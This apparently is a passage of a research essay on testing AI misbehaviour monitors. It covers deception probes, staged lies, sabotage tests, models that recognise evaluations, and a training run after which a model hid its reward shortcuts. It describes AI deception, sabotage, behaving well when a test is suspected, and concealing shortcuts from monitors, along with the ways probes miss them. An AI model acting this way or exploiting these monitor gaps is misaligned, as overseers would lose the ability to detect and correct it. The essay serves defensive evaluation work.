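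Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 900 and answers 100. The monitor catches 95% of the refused requests and 40% of the answered ones. Its overall miss rate is 10.5%, but it misses 60% of the requests that lead to a harmful answer. The misbehaviour that matters is ten times as concentrated on answered requests as the test set is, so L in the transfer bound is 10. The bound on the miss rate is then 10 × 10.5% = 105%, which is uninformative because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

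Testers can fix this with little extra work. They can run their harmful requests through the model several times, have a judge decide which replies comply, and report the miss rate only on the requests the model answered. They have to repeat this for each new version of the model, because it may answer requests that the last one refused. That change could raise the miss rate on answered requests from 10% to 50%, even if the monitor and the test requests stayed the same.

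A similar correction makes sense for agents. If most staged attacks in a test would fail anyway, for instance because the agent lacks the necessary permissions, the miss rate on the few that would succeed is more informative than the miss rate on all of them.

### Staged lies and real ones

Deception is the hardest case because testers may not agree on which stand-ins are deceptive. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. The prompt tells the model it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a breach, and then the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The benchmark would label this dishonest. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably treating the prompt as fiction, so a deception monitor that did not flag the reply may not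 have been wrong.

The same doubt applies to a widely used scenario in which a model plays a trading bot, gets an illegal tip and can hide it from its boss. The model may deceive the boss because it thinks the real user wants it to play that role. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, among others, have used this scenario to evaluate probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations.

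A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to talk the model out of this. If the prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, the false statement was not a lie.

Training a model to deceive may not produce clear examples of deception either. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a reflex, with no aim of misleading her. Researchers can instead label only the cases in which the model writes out a deceptive plan in its reasoning. Those labels are clear, but the test then covers only deception with a written plan. A monitor that searches the reasoning for such plans could score perfectly on it and still miss every case in which the model doesn't write its plan down.

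*AgentDecept* avoids questions about intent by comparing an agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user, but doesn't penalise honest failures. The paper then replays the transcripts through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trains probes on its activations. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold set on neutral turns, they caught 56.8% of the deception at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. These figures leave out any deception the judge failed to recognise.

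Even with good labels, a probe may not generalise from one kind of deception to another. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to recognise false statements, then tested them on SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which agents attempt sabotage. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the language model Kimi K3 did by reading the transcript. For one agent, a large Qwen model, the lead was 25 to 28 percentage points. This is encouraging because lies and sabotage are quite different stand-ins for real misbehaviour, but it only shows transfer from one staged test to another.

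*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tests probes on two models trained to misbehave, a "Liar" and a "Fanatic" that had learned to treat its harmful behaviour as justified. One probe was built from two pairs of answers, to the questions "Are you doing something dangerous?" and "Are you protecting the user?" All the probes caught the Liar at least 96% of the time but missed the Fanatic. A probe that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes will miss a model that has no such conflict.

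*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers 2,000 deception probes built in different ways. The instruction given to the model when collecting training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of data or layer. Matching the instruction to the type of deception raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.697. Operators can match the instruction only to types of deception they already expect.

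### When a model recognises the test

Using stand-ins that involve a real model means assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would in deployment. Smith and colleagues showed several models the prompts from MASK and asked whether they were likely to see such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models mostly answered no, but rated prompts from real developers as much more plausible. When asked to guess the job of each MASK prompt's writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose AI safety researcher or AI engineer. The questions may have caused the suspicion, so these results don't show that models suspect a test without being asked.

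More recent models do raise the possibility that they are being tested themselves. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, testers have no misbehaviour on which to measure the monitor's misses. If it misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, r could be close to 100%.

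A monitor can also look better than it is if the model recognises that a scenario is staged. Examples of acceptable behaviour usually come from real traffic and stand-ins for misbehaviour from staged scenarios, so a probe could separate the two by detecting that the model finds the scenario artificial. Testers can check for this by including honest behaviour in the same scenarios. If the monitor flags 95% of the staged lies and 90% of the honest answers from the same scenes, it is mostly detecting the staging. The pressure-free version of each task in *AgentDecept* and the honest halves of its synthetic dialogues could both serve as controls.

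Training can also create a gap between test and deployment. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) described a training run that accidentally penalised a model for what it wrote about shortcuts in its reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The miss rate of a monitor that caught every openly discussed shortcut and no others would have more than tripled. But the monitor would still have missed nothing on a test set of openly discussed shortcuts collected before the training.

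Stand-ins need replacing when the monitored model changes, because the old transcripts are evidence about the old model's misbehaviour. They are still useful for checking that an update to the monitor hasn't broken anything.

### Holding back whole types

Most tests split each type of stand-in at random between fitting and testing, so everything in the test closely resembles examples used to fit the monitor. A harder test fits the monitor and its threshold without any examples of one type, then measures the misses on that type. Repeating this for each type shows how well the monitor detects misbehaviour that its builders hadn't included. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest that the results will vary widely between types, and the worst result is more informative than the average.

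Suppose testers build and calibrate a monitor without using any of the stand-ins, then test it on nine types and find that its highest miss rate is 35%. If the next type to appear were a random draw from the same source as those nine, the chance that the monitor would miss more than 35% of it is at most 10%. That 10% depends on the number of types, so a thousand more examples of the same nine wouldn't lower it.

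The types of misbehaviour that testers think of are not a representative sample of real misbehaviour. Testers can make their examples more representative by having several teams invent types independently, without access to the monitor, and by adding a type after each real incident. Running the existing monitor on each new incident before changing the monitor is also useful, because it is one of the few chances to compare performance on invented or borrowed examples with performance on real misbehaviour.
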